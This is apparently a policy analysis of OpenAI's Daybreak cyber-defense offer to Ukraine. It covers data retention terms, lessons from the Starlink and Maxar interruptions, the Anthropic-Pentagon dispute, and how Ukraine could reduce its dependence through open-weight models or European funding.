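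Ukraine has also learned to bargain with its military data. *UK gets its hands on Ukraine's Avengers AI data* (Lunden, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to share in Ukraine's work on AI-based defense technology. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems develops AI in Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine was right to recognize how valuable its data is (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). The data is valuable partly because it is constantly updated, since last year's images of the front are a poor guide to this year's. Constant updating probably adds to the value of cyberattack records too.

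Those records are more sensitive than drone video, however, because the log of a break-in shows where a Ukrainian network is weak, while a picture of a Russian tank reveals little about Ukraine. Ukraine also knows that it gets British technology in return for its drone data, but neither side has said how much "experience" Ukraine must provide under Daybreak.

If Ukrainian teams find the tools useful against Russian hackers, OpenAI also gains a public example to cite when selling to other governments worried about Russia. Ukraine may become a paying customer too, for security and other services. *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes the ministry's usual bargain with technology companies, in which the government gets expertise and advanced technology and the companies get to develop products for millions of users.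 OpenAI trails Google in Ukraine's government, since Google already supplies the model behind the state's Diia assistant.

These motives affect how long the help is likely to last. A company that mainly wants to help will stay while the need lasts. One that wants data may lose interest once it has learned enough, and one that wants a customer will eventually charge for its services. OpenAI probably has all three motives, and its staff may disagree about which matters most.

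### What OpenAI may keep

The two sides have not published any data terms for Ukraine. OpenAI's standard terms for business customers are the best guide, and they restrict training on customer data more tightly than storing it.

By default, OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' inputs or outputs, including those of customers who connect their own software to the models, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Customers can choose to allow training. If Ukraine has agreed to supply logs for that purpose, a Ukrainian official must have accepted terms other than the default, and it would be useful to know who. Even without training on customer data, OpenAI's staff can learn a good deal by talking to the teams they support.

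When customers connect their own software to its models, OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. These logs may include the customer's requests and the model's answers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. In May 2025, for example, an American judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve records it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for several months.

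Thirty days is a long time to keep a log that describes an unrepaired flaw. For example, a team might upload the code of a state register on 1 March and learn of a serious flaw from the model that day, but not finish the repair until May. OpenAI may then hold a description of a way into the register throughout March, and the flaw would still be there when the log was deleted.

Zero data retention would avoid most of this, but a Daybreak team has to request it separately. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, the company does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them, and its staff can't review them.

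The drawback is that some misuse becomes visible only over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each request could be innocent, but together they might point to an attack. The same requests could also come from a Ukrainian analyst investigating a break-in.

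OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which looks for such patterns without letting the company's staff see the content. OpenAI generally requires this extra arrangement for GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention. It previewed the system only in August 2026, so the system has a short record. Anthropic instead announced a plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, though it expected customers to dislike this. OpenAI's terms are clearly better for a ministry guarding a list of unrepaired flaws, provided that OpenAI approves the request.

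### Three tests of dependence

A country can use a foreign product heavily without depending on it much. Ukraine's dependence on a product or service can be measured by who, if anyone, can cut it off and how long Ukraine would need to replace it. Ukraine depends little on a laptop seller, because the seller can't take the laptops back and another company could deliver more within weeks. Three episodes show how much more Ukraine can depend on suppliers of other kinds of help.

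In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Reuters reported in July 2025 that later that month he had ordered his staff to switch off coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to recapture, including part of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection, and troops lost their drone video. A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine recaptured the town that November. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

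One company, and apparently one man, could therefore cut off the service, and replacing it would have taken years. When Poland's foreign minister suggested in March 2025 that his country might look for another supplier, Musk replied that there was "no substitute for Starlink". This was only a slight exaggeration. The following month, Starlink had about 50,000 terminals in Ukraine, while its main rival there, the French company Eutelsat, had fewer than 1,000.

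The American government caused the second interruption. On 7 March 2025, a week after Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky argued on camera at the White House, the satellite company Maxar confirmed that Washington had suspended Ukraine's accounts in a US program that gives partners commercial satellite images. Ukraine could no longer use the program to check whether bombers had arrived at a Russian airfield overnight. Washington agreed to resume intelligence sharing on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, and access to the images returned soon afterward.

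The military effect of losing Maxar's images is hard to measure, because the United States had stopped sharing other intelligence at the same time. Russian troops were retaking the town of Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region, at the time, but they had already been gaining ground there. Maxar's contracts with other customers were unaffected. Ukraine lost the images because it received them through the US government, so how a service is delivered can matter as much as which company makes it.

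The third episode was slower. Trump froze most American foreign aid in January 2025, and the aid agency USAID ceased operations that July. Since 2020 USAID had run a project to protect Ukraine's critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, with an initial budget of $38 million. In an opinion piece, Burgess, a former CIA officer, expected its closure to leave gaps in training, in modernizing Ukraine's defenses and in introducing crucial security measures. He did not measure these gaps, and the rise in CERT-UA's incidents that year is poor evidence of them because it had other causes too. Burgess also complained that no US officials had come to that year's cyber forum in Kyiv.

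Equipment that USAID had delivered could presumably stay in use, but training and subscriptions needed new funding. Burgess urged private companies to fill the gap, including with AI that detects threats. Daybreak does roughly that, but it replaces a government program with a company's and leaves Ukraine dependent on a decision made in the United States.

### How Washington can affect an American supplier

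The US government has legal and informal ways to interrupt a service like Daybreak. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain software or technology abroad. These rules apply less clearly when the model stays in an American data center and only its answers go abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted to extend the controls to remote access.

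The US president can also use emergency economic powers to forbid services to a particular territory. Barack Obama did this to Russian-occupied Crimea in December 2014, and within weeks Apple and Google had cut off developers there. Using such powers against Ukraine's own government would be an extraordinary break with past policy.

In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing Kyiv to sign a minerals agreement. Musk denied the report, and the service continued. If the report was right, American officials were able to use a private company's service as leverage without issuing an order to anyone.

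The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen to a supplier that disagrees with Washington. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in defense work.

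Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, two days after OpenAI's Ukrainian announcement, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

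Neither designation bars Anthropic from serving Ukraine, but the case gives other American AI companies a reason to avoid disputes with the Pentagon. OpenAI has Pentagon contracts to lose, so if officials asked it to pause Ukrainian access during peace talks, it might agree even if no law required it to.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. OpenAI can likewise influence the models that Ukrainian teams use, and Ukraine has far less power over OpenAI than the Pentagon has over Anthropic.

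### What Ukraine would lose without Daybreak

OpenAI's terms allow it to cut off access, and the US government could probably force it to do so. Ukraine could also lose the tools if it can't afford them. OpenAI wants defenders to use up its subsidy within six months of September and has not announced a price for afterward. Suppose a Ukrainian team runs searches that would cost $20,000 a month at full price. If free access ended in March 2027, the team would need $240,000 a year to continue, just after reorganizing its work around the tool.

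OpenAI may well extend the offer, because a headline about an AI company cutting off Ukrainian hospitals in wartime would do it a lot of harm. This gives Ukraine some leverage while journalists are interested, but less if OpenAI reduces access gradually, for example by lowering usage limits.

Replacement time varies so much between tasks that a single answer for Daybreak would be misleading. The times below are rough estimates.

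| Use of Daybreak | What remains if access ends | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws | Every patch already installed | Days, if a public model will do; longer for restricted work |
| Repairs in progress | A list of confirmed flaws, some without patches | Days or weeks of work by engineers |
| Sorting logs and warnings | Detection rules written earlier | Days with another model already set up; months if people have to do the work |
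| Training | The skills of the staff | None for people already trained |

If OpenAI closes a hospital's account, the hospital keeps the repairs it has already made to its patient-record system. It loses the means to find new flaws quickly, but the harm from this is gradual. Losing access during repairs is more worrying, because the team knows about flaws but has lost its best help in fixing them.

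Continuous monitoring that relies on a supplier's model stops as soon as access to the model ends. In the first half of 2026 the State Cyber Protection Centre handled about 9,500 alerts, or roughly 52 a day. If each takes half an hour to examine, that is 26 hours of work a day, enough for more than three people working eight-hour shifts, weekends included. If the Centre gave this work to a model, moved those people to other jobs and then lost access, nobody would be reading the alerts until it reassigned staff.

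The Ukrainian teams would therefore be wise to spend the free months mainly on repairs, which will still benefit them after the free period ends. They can also use Daybreak to sort alerts, but they should keep enough people in practice at sorting them by hand. A response team could switch the model off for one day a month to rehearse its backup procedures, which would be as useful to it as the railway's were in 2025.

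### The remedies and their costs

Ukraine already gets AI from several companies. A second supplier for security work would shorten the time needed to replace the first, particularly if it had approved the Ukrainian teams in advance. InternetUA notes that several AI systems also need coordination so that they don't duplicate each other's work during an incident. Each additional supplier also means another set of checks and another company that may hold sensitive code. If the second supplier were Anthropic, its planned 30-day storage could apply to the most capable models. A second American supplier would also offer little protection against a U.S. government decision that affected both companies.

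Open-weight models protect against this much better. Once Ukraine has downloaded a model, no foreign company or government can switch it off, and the code of a state register never has to leave the country. But the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best American ones. Ukraine would want to test them carefully before trusting their advice on a power grid. A server that can run one of the largest models costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs steady electricity in a country where Russia bombs power stations. Ukraine would also have to watch for misuse itself, since no supplier would be doing so.

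This seems a poor replacement for Daybreak on its hardest work but a good backup for monitoring. Sorting alerts takes a lot of computing and exposes a lot of private information, but most individual alerts are not very difficult. For that task, a somewhat weaker model that keeps working through a political crisis may be more useful than a much stronger one that can become unavailable overnight.

Ukraine could ask OpenAI for written terms, which would cost almost nothing. These could include 90 days' notice before OpenAI ends access or starts charging, a promise not to suspend a team during an incident except for serious misuse, zero data retention for sensitive projects, and a clear limit on what "experience" Ukraine has to share. Ukraine has little bargaining power because it pays nothing, but it does have something OpenAI wants. The main weakness of such terms is that they can't overrule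 an order from the US government.

A formal contract also does not always give control to the country that uses the service. After the Pentagon began paying for part of Ukraine's Starlink service, the US military gained more say over how Ukraine could use that part. Ukraine's access became less dependent on Musk's personal decisions but more dependent on Washington. A Pentagon program that paid for Daybreak would probably involve the same trade-off.

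European money would solve the price problem and could replace some of what USAID used to fund. The Tallinn Mechanism, through which governments pool civilian cyber aid for Ukraine, could pay for access after the subsidy ends. It could also pay for Ukrainian engineers, whom Ukraine may need more than access because of its backlog of repairs.

Politics can also disrupt European funding. In August 2025 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a law on aid to Ukrainians, and the Polish government warned that it could no longer legally pay for Ukraine's Starlink service from October. Nawrocki signed a revised law in late September, days before the money would have stopped. A fund with many contributors is less exposed to one president's veto, though it usually takes longer to reach agreement. Washington can still interrupt the service if the fund pays for OpenAI's models. The fund could instead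 buy servers in Ukraine and pay people to run open-weight models on them. Ukraine wouldn't get the best AI available, but the service would be much harder to take away.
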